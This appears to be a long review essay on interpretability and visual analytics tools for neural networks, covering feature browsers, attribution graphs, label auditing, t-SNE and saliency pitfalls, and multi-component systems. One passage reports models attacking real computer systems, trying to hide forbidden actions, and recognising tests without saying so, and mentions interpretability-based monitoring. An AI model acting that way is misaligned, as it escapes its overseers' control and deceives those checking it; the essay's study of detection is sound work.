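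Neuronpedia gives users little guidance on which of its many features to open, so *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) lets them start from a concept. It covers Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google, with one SAE of 16,384 features for each of the model's 26 layers, or 425,984 features in total. Neuronpedia provides descriptions of these features written by GPT-4o mini.

One user typed "plant", and ConceptViz suggested a more specific query about plants and farming. The system turns the query and each feature's description into lists of 3,072 numbers and compares them by cosine similarity. It ranks the layers three times, by how many of the best 10, 100 and 1,000 matches each contains, and averages the ranks. The user chose the fourth layer and, on a map of that layer's features, found one described as "references to plants and plant-related topics".

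The next display compares how strongly a text activates the feature with how well the text fits the description. One text activated the feature strongly but fit the description poorly because it used "plant" to mean a factory. The feature therefore responds to the word "plant" even in a sense the description did not cover.

The user then tested the feature's effect on the output by steering, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations:

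new activations = old activations + strength × direction of the feature

Given the start of a sentence about a beautiful garden, the model wrote more about plants at a high steering strength and less at a negative strength. So the feature responds to a word in the input and promotes a botanical meaning in the output. The user could not have learned this from the description alone. But text about a garden is likely to mention plants anyway, and one prompt is weak evidence. A stronger test would use prompts unrelated to gardens and compare the effect with that of steering random features. Even then, steering shows the effect of amplifying a feature, which may differ from what the feature does in normal use.

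In a second case, one feature responded to superheroes in general. Another responded to characters such as Harry Potter but not to Hercules or the Monkey King, so the user concluded that it represents characters from entertainment franchises. This conclusion is more convincing than a description because it came from examples that could have contradicted it.

Twelve computer science students rated every aspect of ConceptViz at 4.3 or more out of 5. All had to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions", but Li and colleagues report only the students' opinions of the tool, not how well the features they chose matched that concept.

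Another weakness of the ConceptViz map is that it arranges features by the wording of their descriptions. Two features with the same inaccurate description would be neighbours even if the model uses them quite differently. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that arranges features by their directions instead. The tool also groups features into small overlapping neighbourhoods and draws a line between any two neighbourhoods that share a feature, which avoids some of the distortion of a flat map. One neighbourhood contained features for sugar, honey and bees, linking food to animals. However, the tool still uses Neuronpedia's descriptions to decide which features belong to a concept, which Yan and colleagues name as a key limitation.

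### Tracing an answer through features

The attribution graphs that Anthropic published in March 2025 show how features combine to produce a language model's response to a single prompt, which none of these tools does. The nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the features active at each token and layer, and the likely next words. An edge shows how much one node directly contributes to another for this prompt, and its value is the first node's activation times a weight.

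Ordinary neurons make such contributions hard to separate because each applies a nonlinear function to its combined inputs. Anthropic's researchers therefore trained a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but predicts a neuron layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the activations it receives. They then replaced the neurons with the transcoder's features to get a "replacement model" whose parts they could interpret.

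One of their prompts asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. With invented numbers, the score for "Austin" might have these direct contributions:

| Source | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Features that favour naming a capital | 5 |
| Features for Texas | 4 |
| Features for Dallas | 1 |
| Error | 2 |
| Total | 12 |

The features for Texas have incoming edges from those for Dallas, so the user can trace the answer back in two steps, from Austin to Texas and from Texas to Dallas. A weaker route also runs directly from Dallas to Austin.

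The error is the part of the neurons' output that the transcoder failed to predict. The graph includes it as a separate node so that the contributions add up to the correct total. This node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so in the example the graph can't show where 2 of the 12 points came from. The graph also uses fixed attention weights from the original model's run, so it can show that a head carried information from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence, but not why the head attended to "Dallas".

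The replacement model could also reach the right answer in a different way from the original model, so the researchers test a graph by intervening in the original. If the graph is right, suppressing the features for Texas should make "Austin" less likely. In a stricter test, they replaced these features with the ones for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". General damage to the model might have removed "Austin", but it would probably not have produced the right capital of another state.

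Each attribution graph still covers only one prompt, and the same model may answer a differently worded question in another way. Testing the method on problems where researchers already know the answer also helps, as Strobelt and colleagues did for LSTMVis with nested brackets. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* does this for attribution graphs.

### When the labels are wrong

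The graph for Dallas is readable only if the features labelled "Texas" stand for Texas. With many thousands of features, researchers usually have one language model write the labels and another score them, without a correct answer to check against. Even a sensible-looking label is weak evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that SAEs can yield plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which haven't learned anything. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of a dead salmon's brain scans found signs of social emotion.

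Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built *DECODE*, a visual analytics system for finding where feature labels go wrong, and applied it to 16,384 features from one layer of Gemma-2-9b. Each feature has 20 texts that activate it at different strengths, descriptions by three language models, and three automatic scores for each description. DECODE marks the points on which the descriptions agree, since agreement may indicate that they are reliable.

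The user first compares features with similar directions. One feature responded to words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which had its own feature. Each description was accurate, and only a side-by-side comparison showed that the division between the two features made little sense. Next, the user checks whether the descriptions of each remaining feature fit its texts. If they don't, the user decides whether the descriptions missed a pattern in the spelling or form of words, missed a shared topic or context, or failed because the texts have no pattern to describe. Kim and colleagues call this last case "noisy activation".

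Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours labelling features. They gave a final label to about a hundred by hand, and a classifier trained on their decisions labelled the rest.

| Expert | Features with a final label by hand | Well explained | Noisy | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 88 | 8,403 (51%) | 7,123 (43%) | 858 (5%) |
| P2 | 85 | 7,567 (46%) | 7,369 (45%) | 1,448 (9%) |
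| P3 | 106 | 7,319 (45%) | 7,613 (46%) | 1,452 (9%) |

If these figures are right, about half of the features have no adequate description. Better descriptions would help with only a few of them, and most would need a better SAE.

The exact percentages are not reliable, however, because the classifier assigned more than 99 per cent of the labels. To check the labels, one of the DECODE researchers relabelled 233 features with help from Claude Opus 4.8. Kim and colleagues then averaged the F1 scores across categories. The experts' labels scored between 0.60 and 0.65, while the classifier's scored between 0.23 and 0.29. The check was hard because DECODE deliberately gives experts many ambiguous features. The new labels are also one person's judgement.

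The conclusion that most failures come from the SAE is better supported. Excluding arbitrary splits like "sta" and "state", the experts recorded 81 failures by hand, and 61 were noisy features. The sample was not random, but all three experts found the same imbalance.

The automatic scores were worse than the experts' sessions at spotting such features. When Kim and colleagues used cut-off scores in place of human judgement, 58 per cent of the noisy features in the check were classed as well explained, and only 10 per cent were labelled correctly. The experts' sessions, including the labels their classifiers assigned, correctly identified 67 to 87 per cent. Anyone who browses features by description may therefore still find features that score well but have no coherent meaning.

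Descriptions can also mislead people. One expert read the suggested label "missing" before looking at the texts, searched for that idea, found few matches and rejected the label. He later noticed that the texts expressed it in other words, such as "citation omitted", and changed his mind. The two experts who looked at the texts first did not reverse themselves in this way, and Kim and colleagues recommend that tools enforce this order.

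### A return to neurons

Some researchers now question whether SAEs are necessary. Cammarata argues that many neurons in InceptionV1, the model Summit visualizes, were hard to interpret because of faults in its architecture. He reports that with later improvements to the architecture, and the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret.

Cammarata also estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. Many jobs that seem unrelated turn out to have a common origin. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls his essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

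Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reach a similar view by asking what a neuron adds to the model's output instead of what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it adds the name "John". A display of activating texts, such as Neuronpedia's, would make this neuron look polysemantic. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, likewise call neurons sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly, but Cammarata is a co-author, so the paper is not independent support for his essay.

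If these results hold up, a tool like Summit could draw a model's own neurons and avoid the errors that an SAE or transcoder introduces. It would still need a way to choose which neurons to show, and someone would have to check their labels. The John neuron suggests that such a tool should show what a neuron adds as well as what activates it.

### Giving up on a complete explanation

Anthropic's interpretability team, which published the attribution graphs, no longer mainly aims to explain a model completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) explained that the team had shifted over the past year towards work likely to help AI safety within about 18 months. Fully describing a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and more urgent problems have come up.

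Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so reading its written reasoning may reveal less. Anthropic has also had to investigate incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators need to establish what the model was representing when it acted, which they can do without a map of everything it has learned. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier.

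Translating activations directly into sentences is a more promising approach for this purpose. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. This resembles an SAE with a paragraph of text in place of the eight active features. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used the method to find cases in which the model had recognized a test without mentioning it, and checked these findings with other methods.

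A paragraph is easier to read than a list of features, but it can be wrong in the same way as an automatic label. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly require the description to be true. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on tools of this kind, but according to Lindsey they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

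## How strong is the evidence that these tools help their users?

Papers on these tools usually support them with a case study, in which one or two experts use the tool and find something. Subramonyam and Hullman (2023), in *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, examined whether such evidence justifies the papers' claims. They began with 414 papers from 2010 to 2022, 259 from an earlier survey and 155 from their own keyword search. They kept those that presented an interactive visualization, explained how it could help people change a machine learning model, stated design goals and included some evaluation. This left 76 papers, of which they analysed 52. CNNVis, ActiVis, LSTMVis, RNNVis, Summit and the TensorFlow Graph Visualizer are among them.

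| What the paper reports | Papers out of 52 |
|---|---|
| Reasoning from a case study or usage scenario | 52 |
| Users' opinions of the tool | 34 |
| At least one change that someone actually made to a model or its data | 27 |
| At least one such change by an expert user | 15 |
| The effect of a change, described or measured | 19 |
| Measured user performance, such as speed or correct answers | 8 |

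The other 33 papers gave no concrete evidence that the tool had affected a model, though some of those tools may have helped in ways nobody recorded. The 19 papers that reported an effect don't necessarily show that the tool caused it. Subramonyam and Hullman summarize E3's repair in CNNVis as "lowering model error by 9%", but the error remaining after the repair was 9.43 per cent, and batch normalization could account for the whole improvement.

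Subramonyam and Hullman's sample is not random, and they don't explain how they chose the 52 papers from the 76. After a joint trial on five papers, only one person coded each paper. They included only papers with an evaluation, so they can't tell how many tools have none. Their sample also ends before the sparse autoencoder tools appeared. The exact percentages may therefore not hold for the whole field, but the reliance on case studies is so complete that a different sample would probably have shown it too.

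### One success and an average benefit

Subramonyam and Hullman describe individual success cases as existence proofs, which show that a tool can help. Most papers offer one to three such cases. A claim that the tool improves practice is about the average result, so it needs many cases and a baseline of what the same kind of expert would achieve without the tool.

Suppose a tool helps users find a real fault in one session out of ten. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent, if its designers run ten sessions, and 96 per cent if they run thirty. A paper that described only the success would look the same as one about a tool that works nine times out of ten. Subramonyam and Hullman found that papers generally don't explain how their authors chose the examples. The LSTMVis paper says its authors explored many possibilities first, but not whether good ones were hard to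 find.

Comparing a tool with users' usual methods is just as important. If six out of ten developers find a fault using a tool, that suggests the tool is useful only if fewer find it with their usual methods. The RNNVis expert discovered that his restaurant reviews were mostly positive, which he could have learned by counting the labels.

The choice of experts can make a tool look better than it is. In 40 of the 52 papers, the researchers consulted experts about what the tool should do, and in three of those the researchers were among the experts. In several papers, they then asked the same experts to evaluate the result, which Subramonyam and Hullman compare to overfitting. An expert who has spent a year requesting features gets a tool that suits their own questions, and they already know how to read it. Evaluating a tool with its co-designers therefore doesn't show how long a newcomer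 needs to learn the display.

Familiar datasets cause a similar problem. Nine papers used ImageNet, seven used CIFAR-10 and six used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Findings are easier to check on well-known datasets, and papers often treat a tool's display of a known pattern as evidence in its favour. This is a fair test of whether the tool can show real patterns, but not of whether it also appears to show patterns that aren't there. A developer with new data has no earlier findings to compare with.

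### What a design study can claim

Visualization researchers can reasonably reply that many of these papers are design studies, in which researchers work with specialists on a specific problem, build a system for it and record what they learned. The aim is to produce new designs and lessons for other designers. A large trial would make little sense for a prototype that is still changing, and an average score would not explain why a design worked. Subramonyam and Hullman accept much of this and write that it may be too early to expect the results to generalize.

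The reply works for claims that a particular expert found a particular fault, and for claims about the design itself. What Liu and colleagues learned about bundling edges, for example, is useful whether or not CNNVis speeds up debugging. The reply doesn't work for claims that a tool leads to better models, or that people's knowledge generally improves machine learning when they have the right display. Subramonyam and Hullman found that researchers often drew such conclusions from their case studies. They quote one paper's claim that interpreting neural networks with visual analytics "has achieved great success".

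They recommend that authors report how long users needed to learn the tool, what confused them, how the model performed before and after any change, and how much effort it took to find the published examples. None of this requires a trial, and the number of sessions alone would let readers distinguish a tool that works one time in ten from one that works nine times in ten.

### Clusters that the data lack

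Case studies also depend on experts reading the display correctly, which is difficult if the display itself is misleading. Sixteen of the 52 papers used t-SNE or a similar projection. For each point i, t-SNE turns the distances d to all other points into shares that add up to 1:

share of point j = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

It then arranges the dots on the map so that they have similar shares. The width σᵢ depends on a setting called perplexity, roughly the number of close neighbours each point should have.

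These shares don't determine how far apart the groups are. Suppose a photograph has only two neighbours, one from its own class and one from another, and 2σ² is 1. If we add 100 to both squared distances, both exponentials shrink by the same factor, which cancels:

| | Distance to own class | Distance to other class | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 1 | 2 | 0.95 and 0.05 |
| After adding 100 to the squared distances | 10.05 | 10.20 | 0.95 and 0.05 |

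In the original data, the other class is twice as far away. In the altered data, the two distances are almost equal, yet t-SNE receives the same shares. The silhouette score, a common measure of cluster separation, is the difference between the two distances divided by the larger one. It falls from 0.5 to about 0.015.

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) prove in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that for any clustered dataset, there is another with arbitrarily weak clusters that produces exactly the same t-SNE maps. They constructed such a dataset from genetic measurements of 2,638 cells, and its map was very hard to tell from that of the real data. The constructed dataset kept the order of each point's neighbours, but the gaps between the groups had almost disappeared. In other high-dimensional data, adding a single point at the centre destroyed a clustered map.

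These results also show only that a map can mislead, not how often maps of activations do. And earlier work proved that t-SNE does separate clusters that are far enough apart in the data. But false clusters can appear without a specially constructed dataset. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) mapped 500 random points from a 100-dimensional space. With a perplexity of 2, the map showed striking clusters that were absent at 30. A perplexity of 2 is below the usual range of 5 to 50, but a user who keeps changing the setting until some structure appears might well end up there.

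Rerunning the projection is a useful but insufficient check. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) reports that on some datasets the clusters change from run to run, while on others the map is extremely stable even though it is fitting noise. It therefore suggests making small changes to the data before each run and combining the resulting maps.

In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed 136 visual analytics papers that used projections and found that 44 per cent gave no reason for their choice of method. From earlier tests, they conclude that t-SNE and UMAP, a similar method, are suitable for finding neighbours, outliers and clusters, but not for comparing distances or densities, or for judging how well classes are separated. This is a serious limitation for tools that explain classifiers, because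 developers often want to see that separation. Susan, the invented user of ActiVis, looked for it in a t-SNE map of her questions.

t-SNE plots are also a doubtful guide to outliers. Bergam and colleagues prove that t-SNE cannot place one point far from all the others, and found that points distant in the original data often end up inside a cluster. A developer who sees a gap or group in the plot can check it by calculating the silhouette score from the original activations.

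### Explanation maps of a randomized network

Saliency maps can also mislead by looking right without explaining the network. A map that outlines the bird in a photograph looks right to most people, but a program that only traces edges would outline the bird too. To test for this, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the maps before and after. Randomizing the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change.

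A model with two inputs, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, shows how the test works. Its gradient is (w₁, w₂), so new weights give a new explanation. In real networks, maps based on the plain gradient also changed, as did those from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative gradient values to zero at each ReLU on the way back, failed the test. Its maps did not change in any network or dataset tested, even after every layer had random weights, so a developer could not use them to find a fault in the weights.

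Other methods gave mixed results. One multiplies each pixel's brightness by its gradient. A made-up image with two black pixels and two bright ones shows the difficulty:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Trained network: gradient | 3 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Trained network: map | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.8 |
| Random network: gradient | −1 | 4 | −2 | 3 |
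| Random network: map | 0 | 0 | −1.8 | 2.4 |

The signs have reversed, so the two maps show opposite effects for the same pixels. But a heatmap that ignores signs highlights pixels 3 and 4 both times, because black pixels give zero whatever the network has learned. In the experiments, the outline of a bird remained visible after Adebayo and colleagues randomized several blocks of layers, although the correlation between the signed values dropped to about zero.

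They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorized more than 95 per cent of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, yet Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant, which a user could easily have taken for a sensible explanation.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the outcome depends on the task. If a picture contains only one object, maps for a trained and a random network may both highlight it because there is little else to highlight. The paper used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained networks to identify only one of them. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object and gave visibly different maps for a random network.

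This weakens the case for rejecting Guided Backpropagation entirely. The method is still risky for ordinary photographs with one main object, where its maps may look equally convincing whether or not the network has been trained. Passing the randomization test also doesn't prove that a map is correct, since a map can change with the network's weights and still mark the wrong pixels. Bastings and colleagues could test correctness for text because they had planted the tokens that determined the label. The randomization test is still useful for ruling methods out, and designers of new methods still use it, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

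### Trusting a chart without understanding it

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether experienced users notice when an explanation makes no sense. The study covered two widely used tools for models that work on tables of data. One tool plots the parts of a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate contribution from each input feature. The other, SHAP, divides the credit for a more complex model's prediction among the features.

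Kaur and colleagues planted faults in census data that a model used to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. For example, they changed the age to 38 for a tenth of the high earners, imitating a common way of filling in missing values. The model's predictions then spiked at that age. Eleven data scientists at a technology company explored the model with one of the tools and answered questions that pointed towards six problems. Only four noticed something wrong with age, and one noticed that three categories of government employee were the same. On average they identified 2.5 of the six problems, even though any expression of confusion or suspicion counted as identifying one. Yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant wrote of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

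Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, comparing responses to real charts with responses to manipulated ones, in which they had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. This resembles Adebayo's test, but it examines the reader instead of the method. People who saw the manipulated charts were less confident that the model was reasonable. But they were no more likely to voice a suspicion about the data, the model or the tool, and they rated the model about as ready for use as the people who saw the real charts did. Across all the groups, only 18.3 per cent gave it a low rating for readiness.

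Only 5.6 per cent of respondents could accurately explain the score axis in the chart for a single prediction, and 1.9 per cent could do so for the chart of overall importance. The GAM users read their charts more accurately than the SHAP users, so the choice of display matters. People with more experience of machine learning also read the charts better and were less willing to deploy the model.

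This is good evidence that data scientists can trust a chart they don't understand. It is weaker evidence that the tools do harm, because every participant used one. A group with only the raw data might have found fewer than 2.5 problems. The survey also used fixed charts, and neither tool is a visual analytics system for neural networks. Coordinated views could make users more likely to check a suspicious result, or they could make a wrong explanation more persuasive by showing it in several places.

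### Usability and tested understanding

Users' opinions of a tool are limited evidence that it taught them anything, because people can be confident about charts they have misread. Many recent evaluations still depend on such opinions. In *Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation* (2025), two outside experts thought aloud while working through set tasks, then completed usability questionnaires. Using outside experts meant that the designers didn't judge their own tool, but two people can reveal a tool's problems better than they can measure its benefit.

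*NeuroViz* reports a larger study, in which 31 graduate students compared its animations of training with six other tools. The students explored each tool for five to seven minutes without set tasks, then filled in a questionnaire. NeuroViz scored 80.97 on the System Usability Scale, which converts users' agreement with ten statements about a product into a score from 0 to 100. Scores above 68 are generally considered above average. TensorFlow Playground, an older program that trains small networks in a browser, scored 77.82, and the difference was not significant.

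NeuroViz's results against the six other tools are stronger than the paper claims. Researchers making six comparisons can guard against chance findings either by multiplying each p-value by six or by dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by six. The NeuroViz team did both, and so found a significant usability advantage over only four tools. With either correction alone, the usability advantage would be significant over five tools, and mental workload would be significantly lower than with the same five. The comparison is still in some doubt because the paper describes the procedure inconsistently. It says everyone used all seven tools in a single session, but its limitations section puts two of them, including Transformer Explainer, in a separate phase of data collection.

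The study doesn't establish what anyone learned, because all the students had already studied how networks are trained and none took a test. Of the 26 who clearly answered a question about transparency, 19 said the tools had changed how they saw neural networks. The question concerned all the tools, so the result can't be credited to NeuroViz alone.

A test would ask a question that a student can get wrong, such as what a weight of 0.5 becomes after one step of ordinary gradient descent if its gradient is 0.2 and the learning rate is 0.1. The answer is 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.48. A student who thinks that weights move in the direction of the gradient would answer 0.52, but might still enjoy the animation and give the program the highest rating for clarity.

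People's reports of their own understanding are some evidence that they understand. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, people's confidence in their understanding had a correlation of 0.49 with their accuracy in reading the charts, which leaves about three quarters of the variation in accuracy unexplained. Reported and tested understanding also didn't match for the video group in the Transformer Explainer trial. The NeuroViz team plans to measure learning in a later study.

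A trial of debugging tools could use planted faults, as Kaur and colleagues did, and add a comparison group, instead of using a quiz, which won't work for these tools. Researchers would plant known faults, such as wrong labels, in some models and leave others intact. They would give half of the developers the tool and let the rest use their normal methods, then count the faults each group found and the faults each group reported in the intact models.

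## Why do these tools fall short when several components interact?

Nearly all the tools described so far examine one model at a time, so the planted faults in such a trial would all lie in a single model or its data. But many AI products are now multi-component systems, in which several models, agents or programs pass results to one another. An agent is a language model that can act, such as by running code or sending messages. A camera maker's help service, for example, might combine a retriever that searches the manuals for a passage relevant to a customer's question, a language model that answers from that passage, and a program that rejects answers in the wrong form.

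*From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025) describes systems that combine several components as f(L, C, D), where L is the set of language models, C is the set of other components, such as retrievers and tools, and D is the design that connects them. A single-model tool can show one member of L in detail, but not D, which determines what that model receives and what happens to its output.

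The difference between layers and components is partly one of degree, because the layers of a network also pass results to one another. Developers can usually build, test and replace components separately, so it is natural to inspect them separately too. But a system can fail even when every component looks good on its own.

### Two good components and a poor system

Suppose the camera maker's customers ask only yes-or-no questions, so the language model works as a classifier, and the checking program accepts any "yes" or "no". The retriever finds the right passage for 90 per cent of questions. The classifier is right on 95 per cent of its test passages, which are all short. If every question with the wrong passage counts as wrong, a developer would expect the system to answer about 86 per cent of questions correctly (0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855).

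However, two thirds of the passages that the retriever returns are long, and the classifier is right on only 60 per cent of those. For 1,000 questions, the results are:

| What the classifier receives | Questions | Accuracy | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right passage, short | 300 | 95% | 285 |
| Right passage, long | 600 | 60% | 360 |
| Wrong passage | 100 | counted as 0% | 0 |
| All questions | 1,000 | 64.5% | 645 |

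The system is correct about 65 per cent of the time, 21 percentage points less than expected. The problem lies in the passages that the retriever sends to the classifier. DeepNLPVis could reveal the classifier's weakness if the developer loaded those passages, but a developer who thought of doing this would already suspect that they were the problem.

The display also would not show which component to change. The developer could train the classifier on long passages or make the retriever return shorter ones. If shorter passages reduced the retriever's success rate from 90 to 85 per cent, the system would answer 0.85 × 0.95 = 81 per cent of questions correctly. That would be an improvement of 16 percentage points, even though the retriever did worse on its own measure.

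### What single-model tools take for granted

CNNVis needs a graph without loops, and the TensorFlow visualizer draws a model's operations before any input arrives. A fixed graph is enough for these tools because every input goes through the same operations. In a multi-component system, the route through the components can depend on earlier results. Chen and colleagues describe a research assistant whose coordinating layer can request another search before answering. A system that chooses among three components at each of ten steps has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible routes, and a diagram of the three components would not show which route a failed run took.

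Repeated searches also break the assumption of one pass from input to output. If the retriever runs three times for one question, the classifier may process three different passages. ActiVis could give each passage its own row, but it cannot show that the second search was a response to the first answer. Tools for recurrent networks handle repetition, but only of one fixed update, repeated as many times as the length of the text requires.

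Most of the tools also need activations, but developers who build on a commercial language model usually receive only its text, and a search engine or checking program may have no neurons. LIT needs only inputs and outputs, so it could examine some of these components one by one. Even with full access, developers could not compare the activations of two separately trained models, because neuron 12 in one has no particular relation to neuron 12 in the other.

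The fourth assumption is that there is a single labelled dataset. In the example, the developer can use the correct answers to see that the system got 355 questions wrong, but not that the retriever missed 100 of them and the classifier misjudged the other 255. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) calls failure data with explicit root causes "extremely scarce". A failure may also have more than one root cause, so the taxonomy in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for each failure.

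Automatic labelling is unreliable too. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that faulty runs often finish without an error signal, and that language models judging the same runs can disagree about what failed. The test set can also become outdated when the system changes. For example, a new retriever changes the passages that reach the classifier, so the old test set may no longer represent them.

### An error in five stages of translation

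A few visual analytics systems do handle interacting components. Seq2Seq-Vis (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2018) follows a translation through five stages. An encoder turns the source words into vectors, and a decoder does the same for the words translated so far. Attention links the two sets of vectors, a prediction stage gives each possible next word a probability, and a search stage assembles the whole sentence. The search is an ordinary algorithm outside the neural network, so the tool also covers the boundary between the two, which most others leave out.

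In the main example, a model had to translate a German sentence meaning "The longest journeys begin, when it gets dark in the streets". It produced "The longest journey begins, when it gets to the streets", without the word "dark" (*dunkel*). The user checks each stage in turn:

- For the encoder, the tool finds the 20 most similar states from the training data. Most belong to forms of *dunkel*, so the encoder seems to have handled the word correctly.
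- The decoder's states after "gets" and "streets" resemble states that came before "dark", "darker" or "darkness" in the training data.
- Attention links the position after "gets" strongly to *dunkel*.
- The prediction stage gives "to" a slightly higher probability than "dark".
- The search tree does not contain "dark" at all.

The search stage uses beam search, which keeps only the K best partial translations at each step. Suppose K is 1, "to" has a probability of 0.41 and "dark" has 0.39, so the search keeps "to" and drops "dark". If the best way to finish the sentence has a probability of 0.2 after "to" and 0.5 after "dark", the complete translations score 0.41 × 0.2 = 0.082 and 0.39 × 0.5 = 0.195, which means the search dropped the better translation because of a difference of 0.02 at one word.

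The user then clicks on "dark" to force the search to include it, and the model produces the correct translation, which is good evidence that it could finish the sentence correctly. Strobelt and colleagues conclude that the search was probably too narrow, but they did not report a run with a larger K, which would have tested this directly. The error required both a slightly wrong ranking in the prediction stage, which placed "to" above "dark", and a search too narrow to correct it.

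Users can also change the source words, translated words or attention weights and compare the results with the original, so they can test where an error arose instead of inferring it from a picture. This makes Seq2Seq-Vis a good model for tools that cover larger systems. But its designers knew the five stages in advance and gave each a suitable display. They also had to modify the translation software to expose its vectors, search tree and attention weights, and to accept changes from the user. They say that extending the approach to other models would require the same kind of access. The help service would need new displays for its retriever and checking program, and its commercial language model might not offer such access.

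### Two networks that train against each other

The two networks in a generative adversarial network (GAN) interact during training. The generator turns random numbers into fake samples, such as images. The discriminator receives real and fake samples and estimates the probability D that each is real. It learns to tell them apart, while the generator learns to produce fakes that the discriminator rates as real.

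Liu, Shi and colleagues (2017), in *Analyzing the Training Processes of Deep Generative Models*, describe how an expert used DGMTracker to find out why one version of this training gets stuck. He trained a GAN with 5.48 million weights on CIFAR-10, using a loss that the discriminator tries to raise and the generator tries to lower:

loss = average of log D(real image) + average of log(1 − D(fake image))

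The discriminator's loss stopped changing after a few rounds. The expert opened the gradient display at round 8 and saw that the gradients had vanished in every layer, even the discriminator's last one. So he checked that layer's outputs, which were close to 1 for real images and close to 0 for fake ones. The early fakes were so poor that the discriminator had learned to recognize them almost perfectly.

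A short calculation shows why this stops the generator from learning. The discriminator computes a score a and converts it to a probability with D = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ). For a fake image, the slope of log(1 − D) with respect to a is −D. The slope's magnitude is 0.5 when D is 0.5. When D is 0.001, it is 500 times smaller, so the generator gets almost no information about how to improve its images.

Inspecting each network separately would not have revealed a fault. A tool for classifiers would treat an accurate discriminator as a success, and a new generator is bound to make poor images. However, the case mainly tests DGMTracker itself, because researchers already knew that this loss could make gradients vanish. DGMTracker could trace the problem because the two networks formed one differentiable system and all their activations, gradients and weights were available. It could not follow gradients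 through a search engine or a text message between two agents.

*GAN Lab* (Kahng, Thorat and colleagues, 2018) shows the same kind of interaction to learners. It replaces images with points on a plane, so that real samples, fake samples and the discriminator's ratings all fit on one map. The discriminator rates samples in the green areas as likely real. Short lines show where the generator's next update will push each fake sample, and these point towards the green areas.

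A separate graph shows the two networks as boxes, each with a backward loop that represents its training. An early version lacked this graph, and even machine learning experts found the tool hard to use without it.

Users can train either network alone. In one scenario, a hypothetical learner trains only the generator. The fake samples move towards the real ones and then overshoot, because they follow a map that is no longer correct. When she trains only the discriminator, the map changes but the samples stay where they are. When she alternates between the two, the fake samples finally match the real ones. This shows the interaction clearly because the user can hold one network fixed while changing the other.

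In another scenario, updating the discriminator three times for each generator update speeds up training, but in the DGMTracker case, the discriminator's early success halted training. Whether a stronger discriminator helps therefore depends on the generator and the loss.

Kahng and colleagues did not measure what people learn from the tool, and they leave open whether behaviour seen with points on a plane carries over to images. The tool can show both networks on one map because both deal with the same kind of point. A manual passage, a search query and the answer "yes" have no common plane on which to plot them.

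### Thirteen models that never meet

A tool can include many models without showing any interaction between them. *VAC-CNN* (Xuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) helps beginners compare 13 ready-made image classifiers on ImageNet. Users can see accuracy and other measures for all of them, then choose several and view heatmaps of the image regions that influenced each one's answer. Earlier tools that explained what the models were doing usually compared only two.

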